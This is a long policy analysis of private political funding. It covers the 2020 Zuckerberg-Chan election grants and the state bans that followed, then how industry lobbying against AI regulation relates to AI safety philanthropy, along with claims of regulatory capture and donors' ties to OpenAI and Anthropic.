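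Most grants were much smaller relative to local budgets. *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?* (Lal and Thompson, 2024) reports that the median county with a grant received about $0.81 per adult resident. Local governments typically spend about $8 per eligible citizen on elections, so this was an increase of roughly 10%.

### The charge of favouring Democrats

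Scott Walter, the president of the Capital Research Center, said that former Democratic operatives ran the Center for Tech and Civic Life to help their party. He asked people to imagine the reaction if the conservative donor Charles Koch's foundation had become involved with election officials (Ballotpedia's *Legislation governing private funding for election administration in the United States, 2026*). Many people who defended the grants would surely have objected to Koch's money.

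Two complaints to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, made the case in detail. The first said that 24 of the 25 largest recipients had favoured Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that the nonprofit's director had been an Obama Foundation fellow. The second cited the Capital Research Center's figures for Pennsylvania, where grants went to 10 of the 13 counties Joe Biden won and 12 of the 54 Donald Trump won. Those 12 received 7% of the money.

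The nonprofit replied that it had invited every election office in the country to apply and given every eligible applicant at least $5,000. Its recipients included 42 counties in Oklahoma, where Trump had won every county in 2016. Zuckerberg and Chan added that Trump had won more than 60% of the places that received grants.

Both sets of figures can be right, since the critics were mostly counting dollars and the defenders were counting places. Neither set proves partisan intent. A programme that bases its grants partly on the number of voters will give the largest ones to big cities, which mostly vote Democratic, whatever its designers' politics.

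Democratic areas were also more likely to receive a grant at all. Lal and Thompson found that about 30% of counties where Trump had won around three-quarters of the vote in 2016 got one, compared with 65% of counties where Clinton had won that share. Because the nonprofit funded every eligible applicant, the gap came from who applied. Among otherwise similar counties, those that had elected a Democrat to run elections were 8 percentage points more likely to receive a grant. Lal and Thompson could not tell whether this was because these officials expected higher costs from mail voting, were keener on the programme, or were more likely to hear of it.

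The open invitation is a weaker defence of the earliest grants, because the nonprofit made them, including some in Wisconsin in July 2020, before it opened applications to everyone. The first complaint put these early grants at $30.66 million and said they went to Democratic strongholds in six states, most of them competitive. Zuckerberg and Chan do not appear to have paid for them, but critics used them as evidence against the whole programme.

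### What the grants did to turnout and results

Within weeks of the election, Hing and colleagues compared counties in Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania and found no consistent difference in turnout between those with grants and those without. Conservative writers published analyses that claimed to find one. Such simple comparisons are unreliable because the counties that applied for grants differed from the others in many ways.

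Lal and Thompson used results from 2,594 counties, 924 of them with grants, in the eight presidential elections from 1992 to 2020. They could not just compare how much each group had changed by 2020, because the Democratic share of the vote had been falling more slowly in the counties with grants for years. They therefore gave each county without a grant a weight, chosen so that the weighted average of these counties followed the same path before 2020 as the counties with grants. They also weighted the earlier elections, favouring those that best predicted 2020. They then chose the effect τ that minimised this sum over all counties and elections:

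Σ (Yᵢₜ − αᵢ − βₜ − τWᵢₜ)² ωᵢλₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the Democratic vote share, or turnout, in county i at election t. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between counties, and βₜ accounts for national swings between elections. Wᵢₜ is 1 for a county with a grant in 2020 and 0 otherwise, and ωᵢ and λₜ are the county and election weights. As a check, Lal and Thompson applied the method as if the grants had arrived in 2016, and correctly found no significant effect.

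Their estimates, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, depend heavily on whether they used the weights:

| Method | Effect on Democratic vote share | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 3.26 (0.35) | 0.24 (0.21) |
| Election weights only | 0.36 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.13) |
| County weights only | 0.11 (0.12) | −0.03 (0.15) |
| Both | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.13) |

Lal and Thompson prefer the version with both sets of weights, which rules out an average gain for Democrats of more than about 0.25 points. They also subtracted the estimated effects from the 2020 results to see whether the winner of any state would have changed. No winner changed under two of the three weighted estimates. Under the largest, 0.36 points, Biden would have lost Georgia and Arizona but still won the presidency. They consider that estimate the least plausible because it assumes that counties with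 and without grants would otherwise have shifted identically between 2016 and 2020.

An effect close to zero makes sense given what the money bought. In one of their examples, extra poll workers cut waiting times by ten minutes at one of a county's two equally busy polling places, which raises turnout there by 0.17 percentage points. Even if that polling place votes three to one for Democrats and the other votes three to one for Republicans, the Democratic share of the county's vote rises by only 0.021 points.

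The study is less conclusive about the closest states. Its main analysis leaves out ten states where towns and cities run elections, including Michigan and Wisconsin. A separate analysis of Wisconsin put the Democratic gain at 0.11 points but could not rule out a gain of 0.48. In states decided by less than 5 points, the estimate was 0.54 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but larger than the effect that would have flipped Georgia and Arizona. When Lal and Thompson instead used a forecaster's list of battleground states, the estimate was close to the national one.

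They also could not measure whether the grants made counting faster or more secure, which were among the main reasons for giving them. Their result applies to grants that were open to all and spent largely on staff and equipment, so a donor who set out to help one party might achieve more.

### Lawsuits and complaints

Trump's allies sued over the grants in at least nine states, and by December 2020 judges had rejected every claim. In July 2022 the Federal Election Commission dismissed both complaints. The commission, which can have no more than three members from the same party, voted 6–0 on the first, according to the case summary, *MUR #7854*.

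The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) explains that the grants would count as campaign contributions only if their purpose was to influence a federal election, and that a benefit to one candidate does not prove that purpose. It called the supposed link between the donors and an electoral aim "speculative at best". The commission did not open a full investigation, so it relied on the evidence in the complaints and replies and did not examine anyone's private messages.

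### The state bans

Court challenges to the grants failed, but state legislatures could still restrict them. Eleven states had banned or limited private election funding by the end of 2021, and 29 had by June 2026, according to *Public Opinion on Private Funding of Public Elections* (Gaines, Gimpel and Reeves, 2026). The examples below come from a survey of the laws by Tan, Yoder and colleagues (2025).

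| State | Form and year | Rule | Penalty stated in the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Statute, 2021 | Public bodies may not use private money to run elections | None |
| Georgia | Statute, 2021 | Officials may not accept private contributions to conduct elections, apart from small items, volunteers and polling places | Felony, with at least a year in prison |
| Texas | Statute, 2021 | Counties need the consent of state leaders for gifts of $1,000 or more | None |
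| Pennsylvania | Statute, 2022 | Only public money may pay for elections and voter registration | Misdemeanour, with up to two years in prison |
| Louisiana | Constitution, 2023 | No private or foreign money or services, unless the election code allows them | None |
| Wisconsin | Constitution, 2024 | Officials may not apply for or use donated money or equipment | None |

Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governorship in most of the states that passed bans. Some Democratic governors vetoed bans, including North Carolina's, but North Carolina had one by 2024 anyway. Voters approved amendments banning private election grants in Louisiana, by 73% to 27%, and Wisconsin, by 54% to 46%. But in 2022 Michigan's voters approved an amendment protecting local governments' right to accept such gifts, though it also made several other changes to voting. Members of Congress have proposed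 a national ban in three successive Congresses, but none has passed.

Voters were less divided by party than their legislators. Gaines and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 adults in two rounds in 2024. Among people who saw no arguments about the grants, 38% in the first round and 34% in the second wanted a complete ban, while about as many or more said they didn't know enough to answer. Only 2% would have allowed the grants without regulation. If anything, Democrats were very slightly more hostile to the grants than Republicans.

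All 29 states acted after the 2020 election, and critics named the laws after the donor, so it is hard to believe most of them would have passed without the grants. This makes the bans an unusually clear case of backlash that can be traced to funding. But Trump's claims of fraud must have contributed too, because they gave Republican legislators a reason to attack anything that had helped officials handle mail ballots. The same grants might have provoked fewer bans if the loser had conceded.

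The backlash was also far out of proportion to any measured effect on the vote. Lal and Thompson published their results in May 2024, after all but one of the 29 states had acted, so the best evidence came too late to influence most legislators. It might not have changed their minds anyway, since a legislator could accept that the 2020 grants did no harm and still worry that the next donor would target grants more effectively, or that people would distrust an election partly funded by a billionaire.

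Even people who welcomed the money had such doubts. Rachael Cobb, a political scientist at Suffolk University, called the money critical in 2020 but thought relying on private funding would be "corrosive" over time. Zuckerberg agreed that the government should have paid.

### Who lost the money

Only a few of the states with bans seem to have provided other funding, according to Tan and colleagues. Their employer, the Center for Election Innovation & Research, distributed some of the 2020 grants. The main exception is Pennsylvania, where the Democratic governor signed the ban as part of a compromise that also created state grants for counties. Missouri lets its secretary of state collect and distribute limited private donations, but only in even-numbered years when the state has cut its own election funding.

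The bans had little effect on Zuckerberg and Chan, who had described their gifts as a one-time response to the pandemic and have not repeated them. Election offices and other donors were affected more. Like the 1969 restrictions on foundations, the bans apply to funders who had nothing to do with the original dispute. The Center for Tech and Civic Life has continued to make grants with other money, partly through a new programme, the U.S. Alliance for Election Excellence. However, Indiana now forbids its local governments to join programmes run by any organisation that has directly paid for elections, which seems to rule out the Alliance.

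All of the seven main swing states of 2024 except Michigan and Nevada now have bans. Most of the other states without bans vote Democratic. A donor could freely repeat the 2020 offer in only 21 states, so even a programme with no partisan aim would now send most of its money to Democratic states.

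## Would industry have fought AI regulation without safety philanthropy?

Few states would have banned private election grants if Zuckerberg and Chan had never made any. It is harder to judge whether industry would have fought AI regulation without safety philanthropy, because companies resist costly rules anyway.

Without safety donors, California might still have debated SB 1047 in 2024, with a union or consumer group as its sponsor. Or there might have been no bill to oppose, because nobody would have paid the people who helped write it. To judge whether its own name and money make opposition worse, a funder needs to compare what happened with the first scenario. The second scenario also matters, because a campaign can rouse opponents who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

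Judging what would have happened without safety philanthropy means asking whether anyone would have opposed AI regulation, how strongly, what they would have targeted, and what they would have said. Several laws and bills that safety donors had little or nothing to do with help answer these questions.

### Colorado's law against biased decisions

On 8 May 2024, Colorado's legislature passed the first broad state law on AI. Byte Back (2024), a law blog, traced it to a group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states who had begun meeting the previous summer. Connecticut state senator James Maroney led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, ran its meetings. Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, then introduced a bill that closely followed Maroney's. No AI safety donor appears in Byte Back's account. Public First did support one of the bill's sponsors, Manny Rutinel,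 but only in his 2026 race for Congress.

Under the law, companies that built or used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment would have to take reasonable care to prevent illegal discrimination. Companies using it would also have to assess its effects and tell the people concerned, though small businesses would be exempt from some of these duties. The original bill had a section on general-purpose models, the kind that most worries safety donors, but the sponsors removed it after complaints.

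Business leaders still warned that the bill could drive out start-ups, according to The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business news site. Maroney's version died after Connecticut's governor threatened a veto. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's bill with reservations.

The heaviest lobbying came in August 2025, when Polis called a special session, mainly about the budget, and also asked legislators to revise the AI law before it took effect. Two Colorado Sun reporters told Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law*, that 127 groups had paid lobbyists to influence the outcome. Many came from technology or health care, and the groups included Google, Amazon, Verizon and PayPal. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* quotes an Axios count of roughly 150 lobbyists for the six-day session. Jesse Paul, one of the Colorado Sun reporters, didn't find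 that number remarkable for a big Colorado bill. He was more struck by the bitterness and by how many industries wanted different things.

The companies' positions depended on the wording of the law. Rodriguez offered a revision that cut some reporting duties but changed who would be liable for a discriminatory decision. Technology companies decided this was worse than the original law and asked only for a delay. They got one, from February to June 2026. Some also complained that nobody had involved them in 2024. Paul thought the complaint was fair, although Byte Back reported that Maroney and Rodriguez had circulated a draft before their sessions opened.

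xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law in court in April 2026. The state's attorney general then agreed to suspend enforcement, and on 27 April a magistrate judge issued an order blocking it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, among other provisions, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies will still have to tell people about automated decisions, and people can correct wrong information and sometimes ask for a human to review the result. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) counted the rewrite among the business lobby's biggest wins of the year.

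Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement unhappily, blamed "massive amounts of money", which he joked could have paid for a new wing of the Capitol (Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026)). He gave no figure, and nobody seems to have published one. Clients paid Colorado lobbyists a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year (Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024)), but that total covers lobbying on every subject. Money was not the only pressure, since Rodriguez also mentioned the Trump administration's hostility to such laws, and consumer advocates had helped negotiate the new text.

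Colorado therefore ended up roughly where California did after SB 1047, with disclosure rules but no duty of care. Opponents of regulation in Colorado got this result without a safety donor to attack.

### California's bills on automated decisions and chatbots

The closest comparison with SB 1047 is AB 2930, which the same legislature considered in the same year. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wanted to ban discriminatory AI in fields such as housing, finance and health care, and to make developers assess their systems. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills. Nearly 100 companies in many other industries, including the drugmaker Pfizer and the dating-app company Bumble, also opposed AB 2930. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it after a Senate committee limited it to employment, while SB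 1047 reached the governor.

AB 2930 had more opponents because it would have affected any business that used AI for important decisions, while SB 1047 would have bound only a handful of developers.

Bauer-Kahan returned in 2025 with AB 1018, which would have let people appeal automated decisions about them. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union sponsored the bill. The Assembly passed it 50–16 in June, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), almost the same margin as SB 1047's 48–16. But the SB 1047 vote came after a summer of lobbying against that bill, while the Assembly voted on AB 1018 before the lobbying against it peaked.

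LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation* reported that AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents, including the hospital group Kaiser Permanente, Andreessen Horowitz and the policymaking body for the state's courts, which expected the bill to cost the state up to $300 million a year. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and OpenAI, ran video advertisements. An official at TechEquity, a sponsor of the bill, said she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it in its final week than she had seen for any earlier AI bill. That is one person's impression, but she had also lived through the fight over SB 1047.

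The opposition continued even after Bauer-Kahan exempted generative AI models, and she paused the bill that September. Deborah Raji had worried in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's fellows would distract Congress from problems like discrimination. She supported AB 1018's disclosure rules, thought corporate influence was behind the delay, and was disappointed that the bill wasn't the priority for "AI policy folks".

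Even a bill to protect children from chatbots met organised resistance. AB 1064, also by Bauer-Kahan, would have restricted children's access to chatbots that simulate a human relationship. Its sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported support from nearly 70 organisations in *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). TechNet, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, advertised against the bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Membership doesn't show that Anthropic wanted the campaign. WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* cites an estimate by the advocacy group Tech Oversight California that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months fighting that year's AI bills, of which AB 1064 was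 one.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a chatbot bill, on 13 October 2025 and signed a narrower one. On the same day he vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire people. A year later he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of chatbot operators, and SB 947, on automated firing, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

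| Measure | Main backers | Main opponents | Scale of opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 (frontier models) | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups | AI companies, investors, start-up founders | No total for this bill | Vetoed; SB 53 signed in 2025 |
| AB 2930, 2024 (automated decisions) | TechEquity and others | Large technology companies, firms in many industries | Nearly 100 companies beyond the technology giants | Withdrawn |
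| AB 1018, 2025 (automated decisions) | TechEquity Action, a service workers' union | TechNet, hospitals, investors, state courts | More than 70 opponents | Paused in September 2025 |
| AB 1064, 2025 (children's chatbots) | Common Sense Media | TechNet and other trade groups | At least $2.5 million against a group of AI bills | Vetoed; SB 1119 signed in 2026 |
| SB 7, 2025, and SB 947, 2026 (automated firing) | Unions | California Chamber of Commerce led opposition to SB 947 | No total | First vetoed, second signed |
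| Colorado AI Act, 2024 (discrimination) | State legislators; unions and consumer groups later defended it | Technology, health care and business groups | 127 groups hired lobbyists for one session | Delayed, then replaced |

Newsom vetoed three AI bills from three different movements, including SB 1047, and in each case signed a bill on the same subject about a year later. SB 53 may therefore owe less to the safety groups' work than to Newsom's habits. Outside events also helped, at least for the child-safety bills. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026) noted that the legislature approved its online child-safety bills shortly after Meta announced a $17.1 billion settlement over harm to children.

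### Privacy, cryptocurrency and Europe

All these bills have the same weakness as evidence. The campaign for SB 1047 was already under way by 2024, and it may have made companies and investors warier, so that they fought later AI bills harder no matter who wrote them. Older cases don't have this problem.

In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent over $3 million of his own money to put a consumer privacy law before California's voters. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing him. The legislature then unanimously passed a somewhat weaker law, and Mactaggart withdrew his initiative in return. Business groups were soon asking Congress for a federal law that would override California's. This privacy fight had a rich donor, industry opposition and a push for preemption years before the fight over frontier models. Opponents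 also more quietly limited the law's influence elsewhere. Lima-Strong notes that other states have mostly copied versions friendlier to technology companies.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, shows that technology investors did not need to learn election spending from AI safety donors. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of its money. In early 2024, months before SB 1047 reached a floor vote, it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. She lost, as did the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown that November. In July 2025 Trump signed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Andreessen Horowitz could easily have used the same method for AI without SB 1047. But the comparison is imperfect, because crypto companies were already fighting regulators in court and had more urgent reasons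 to spend.

The European Union's AI Act is a mixed case. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use and had no special rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a safety funder, pressed early on for the Act to cover them. But OpenAI lobbied too. Time reported in 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In June 2023, over 150 executives, many from European manufacturers, signed a letter warning that the draft rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

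That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding duties with immediate penalties. France had a promising developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The final act kept binding rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models and some exemptions for open ones. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €113 million a year in 2023, but this covers all digital policy, not only AI. The opponents clearly had commercial motives that did not depend on the institute. It is much less clear whether the rules they opposed would have existed without it, because ChatGPT appeared while the act was still under negotiation and would have put the subject on the agenda anyway.

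### What the lobbying totals can show

Federal lobbying on AI has grown quickly. OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles official filings, counted 158 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2022, 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's total spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3.1 million over the same years.

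These figures are weak evidence of what caused the growth. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI important to many companies at once, and Congress began holding hearings on AI. Safety groups also began lobbying around then, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes. However, the 158 organisations in 2022 show that many were interested before the Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023.

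Like California's lobbying records, the federal filings don't show how much anyone spent opposing a particular bill. The groups that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent over $957 million on lobbying, much of it on other subjects. The counts also include organisations that wanted more regulation, and they leave out lobbying in state capitals, where most of the bills compared here were fought over. Some of Anthropic's spending may have gone towards rules that safety donors support.

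### Accusations about data-centre money

Republican officials have also accused opponents of data centres of serving hidden funders, though different ones. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* announced a letter in which three Republican chairmen asked the FBI director and the president's science advisers about foreign campaigns against American data centres. It cited a Bitcoin Policy Institute report that traced money from foreign billionaires and Neville Roy Singham's network through American nonprofits. It also cited a report by the advocacy group Power the Future, which blamed rich donors who it said were copying environmental campaigns against energy projects.

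These accusations concern foreign influence, not effective altruism or a movement of AI doomers. But like the White House memo, they treat widespread concern about AI as the product of a few people's money. The announcement gives no sums, and many people oppose data centres for the simpler reason that they live near one or worry about their electricity bills.

People other than Republicans also blame their opponents' money. Rodriguez blamed money for the loss of his law, and in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* the group's founder blamed pressure from technology companies for the veto of AB 1064. These complaints are better founded than most because the companies' lobbying is on record, but they still suggest that people who lose a fight over AI policy often blame the other side's funding. If safety donors had stayed out, officials would probably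 have looked for other funders to accuse.

### Opposition that safety funders did provoke

Some of the opposition to AI safety bills is hard to imagine without the movement that safety donors supported. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen described people warning about AI as a cult and said some were "paid to be doomers". He published it eight months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Andreessen objected to the movement's ideas as well as to regulatory costs, and donors had spent years helping those ideas spread.

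In its 2026 attacks, the administration names effective altruism explicitly. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, dates the administration's hostility to the movement from Jacob Coxon's resignation that September. But the administration had already joined the lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law that spring, when effective altruism had nothing to do with the case. So dislike of the movement is probably not the main reason the administration opposes state AI laws, though it may explain some of the intensity of that opposition and certainly explains the slogans.

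Better evidence comes from the start-up founders and open-model developers who fought SB 1047. The bill would have placed direct duties on almost none of them, so ordinary compliance costs can't explain why they mobilised. Some feared that Meta would stop publishing strong models, some believed false rumours about jail, and some distrusted the safety movement. The same bill, sponsored by a union, would have raised just as much fear about Meta's models but perhaps less distrust.

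Investors and smaller companies also fought bills that had no safety group behind them. In Colorado, the Colorado Independent AI Coalition hired one of the state's most powerful lobbyists, although reporters could not establish who was behind the coalition. Andreessen Horowitz opposed AB 1018 partly because it would impose costs on companies outside California. Neither bill seems to have drawn a public campaign like the one founders ran against SB 1047. But both bills concerned the uses of AI, so the difference could be due to their subject rather than their sponsors.

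Finally, some fights happened only because a frontier safety bill existed. KQED reported that Wiener had the idea for SB 1047 before he found sponsors, and that European officials visited him to encourage rules like their own. He might have introduced a bill without the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but it would probably have been less detailed, and perhaps less demanding, because the fund supplied much of the technical advice. Without the RAISE Act, Leading the Future would have had little reason to make Alex Bores its first target.

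### Four answers from a handful of cases

Industry would almost certainly have opposed some AI regulation even without safety philanthropy. Companies fought privacy rules in 2018, discrimination rules in Colorado and protections for children in California. But Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported a 2024 California bill to label AI-generated content. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, which supported SB 1047, argued that much of the industry does not want regulation and, above all, does not want liability. The labelling bill is evidence against the first part of that claim, but Colorado supports the second, because a dispute over liability helped defeat a compromise there.

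It is less certain how strong the opposition would have been. Bills without safety funders attracted at least as many organised opponents, and AB 2930 did worse in the legislature than SB 1047. However, a list of opponents doesn't measure how hard each one fought. SB 1047 drew opposition from people it would barely have regulated, which suggests that the safety movement added some opposition beyond what the bill's costs would predict. No one has published a reliable estimate of how much.

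Safety funders probably had their largest effect on which bills and legislators companies opposed. Without those funders, companies would still have spent heavily in state capitals, but mostly over rules on discrimination, children, privacy and employment. They would have had less frontier-model regulation to fight, at least until the incidents of 2026, and fewer legislators would have been known mainly for supporting it.

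Without safety philanthropy, the wording of industry's opposition would have changed only in part. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, points out that business groups warned about "stifling innovation" when they opposed a California bill in 2021 and a federal one in 2022, and used the same argument against SB 1047 and Colorado's act. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that supports such laws, but the companies' own letters support her account. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1018 a "cost driver" in its letter *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Opponents of these bills seem to have said much less about who paid the sponsors. Safety funding's clearest addition was the talk of doomers and effective altruists.

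This evidence comes from about half a dozen measures, most of them from two states and most from 2024 or later. Newsom decided on nearly all the California bills that reached a governor, so his preferences could explain several outcomes that look like separate evidence. The bills differ in subject as well as sponsor. The most useful comparison would be a strict frontier-model bill with no safety group behind it, but there is no clear example of one.

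## How well the capture accusation fits the evidence

Critics who say AI policy has been captured usually make one of three claims. Some say AI companies support safety rules to shut out rivals. Others say donors place staff in government who then steer policy. The third and vaguest claim is that officials have absorbed one group's view of AI's dangers. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* contained all three, and critics still conflate them, although evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

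*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. The definition is about companies, but both conditions can be applied to donors. A donor who persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them, and a bad rule that suits a donor isn't proof of capture without evidence that the donor's influence led to it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the same point about companies and agency rules.

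People also disagree about what the public interest is. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Checking what each claim predicts is easier than settling that disagreement.

| Claim | Critics in academia, watchdogs and the left | Critics in industry and on the right | What the claim predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies use safety rules to shut out rivals | Deborah Raji, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen | Leading companies back strict rules, and smaller rivals bear most of the cost |
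| Donors place staff who steer the government | Tim Stretton, Venkatasubramanian | The Washington Examiner | Offices with funded staff adopt the donor's policies more often than similar offices without them |
| Officials absorb one group's view of AI | Raji, Venkatasubramanian | The Trump adviser who wrote the September 2026 memo | Officials believe more than the evidence supports and neglect other problems |

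### Shutting out rivals

Licensing is the critics' best example. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences for advanced AI, when OpenAI led the market and would easily have got one. At the same hearing, he said a new law should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers (Leach 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). But a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence. A company that saw safety rules as a way to keep out competitors would have had good reason to support that bill.

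Anthropic opposed licensing, gave SB 1047 qualified support after Scott Wiener softened it, and endorsed the milder SB 53. The effective altruism forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* accuses the company of lobbying against strong regulation, while Sacks accuses it of frightening states into regulating too much. Both could be right if Anthropic wants rules that it can meet cheaply and its competitors can't, so it matters which companies would bear the cost of complying.

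Neither California bill was a good way to keep out new competitors. SB 1047 would have exempted almost every start-up. Most of SB 53's duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so they would cover Anthropic but not a start-up that trained a frontier model before it had many customers.

The critics have a better argument about open models. SB 1047's limits on publishing powerful models would have hurt Meta more than Anthropic or OpenAI. Both Anthropic and OpenAI might have gained from that, but only Anthropic supported the bill, and its support was qualified.

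Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors. One interviewee thought AI developers weren't trying to do this yet because they had not made money from their products. That reason is out of date now that investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for frontier companies.

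Zvi Mowshowitz adds that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction risk, which would be odd if they were spreading fear to get favourable rules. This is a reasonable point, but companies have ordinary reasons to keep employees quiet, and Anthropic's chief executive often talks about the danger.

Wei and colleagues also question whether some people who make the accusation are sincere. Their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and had a financial interest in defeating the rules it described as capture.

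### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how a rule can serve moral campaigners and profit-seekers at once. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because the legal shops were closed on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the two groups did not have to work together.

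Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted government protection from start-ups and open-source software as the bootleggers.

The theory is useful because it doesn't require anyone to lie, so a donor's sincerity doesn't refute it. But the theory doesn't show that a rule is bad, because closing liquor shops on Sundays might reduce drinking no matter who profits.

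The theory fits only when the two groups want the same rule. Anthropic and the safety groups both supported SB 53 in 2025, but they often want different rules. The safety groups wanted a stricter SB 1047 than Anthropic did, and the Center for AI Safety has since accused the company of lobbying for self-serving rules. The theory fits the opposition to SB 1047 about as well, since academics who believed in open science opposed the bill alongside investors whose start-ups depended on free models.

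### Donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the theory, safety donors could also be bootleggers themselves, because several have had money or relatives in the companies they want to regulate.

| Date | Tie |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Altman leads a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy announces $30 million for OpenAI over three years; Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, is to join OpenAI's board |
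| 2021 | Karnofsky leaves the board; Jaan Tallinn leads Anthropic's $124 million funding round, and Moskovitz takes part |
| 2023 | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy is one of Anthropic's four directors; Jason Matheny, head of the Open Philanthropy grantee RAND, joins the trust that helps choose them |
| 2025 | Anthropic hires Karnofsky; Moskovitz and Cari Tuna move Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle |

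OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, and it approached Open Philanthropy first. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant depended less on the money than on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. The grant page also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

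Five months after announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones because, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some had intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. That concern is understandable for disclosures about who lives with whom, but without them outsiders can't tell how common these ties were.

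The parties have answered most of the financial questions. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. RAND said the same of Matheny. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any return on his Anthropic investment into his philanthropy. Accounts of what happened to the shares differ. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, says he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Tuna said the move took place in early 2025, and Moskovitz said in September 2026 that all of the shares were in their foundation. Karnofsky has said publicly that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

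One large tie, a $500 million investment in Anthropic by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, has ended. Fortune (2025) reported that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024, after FTX had collapsed, and that the money went towards repaying the exchange's customers.

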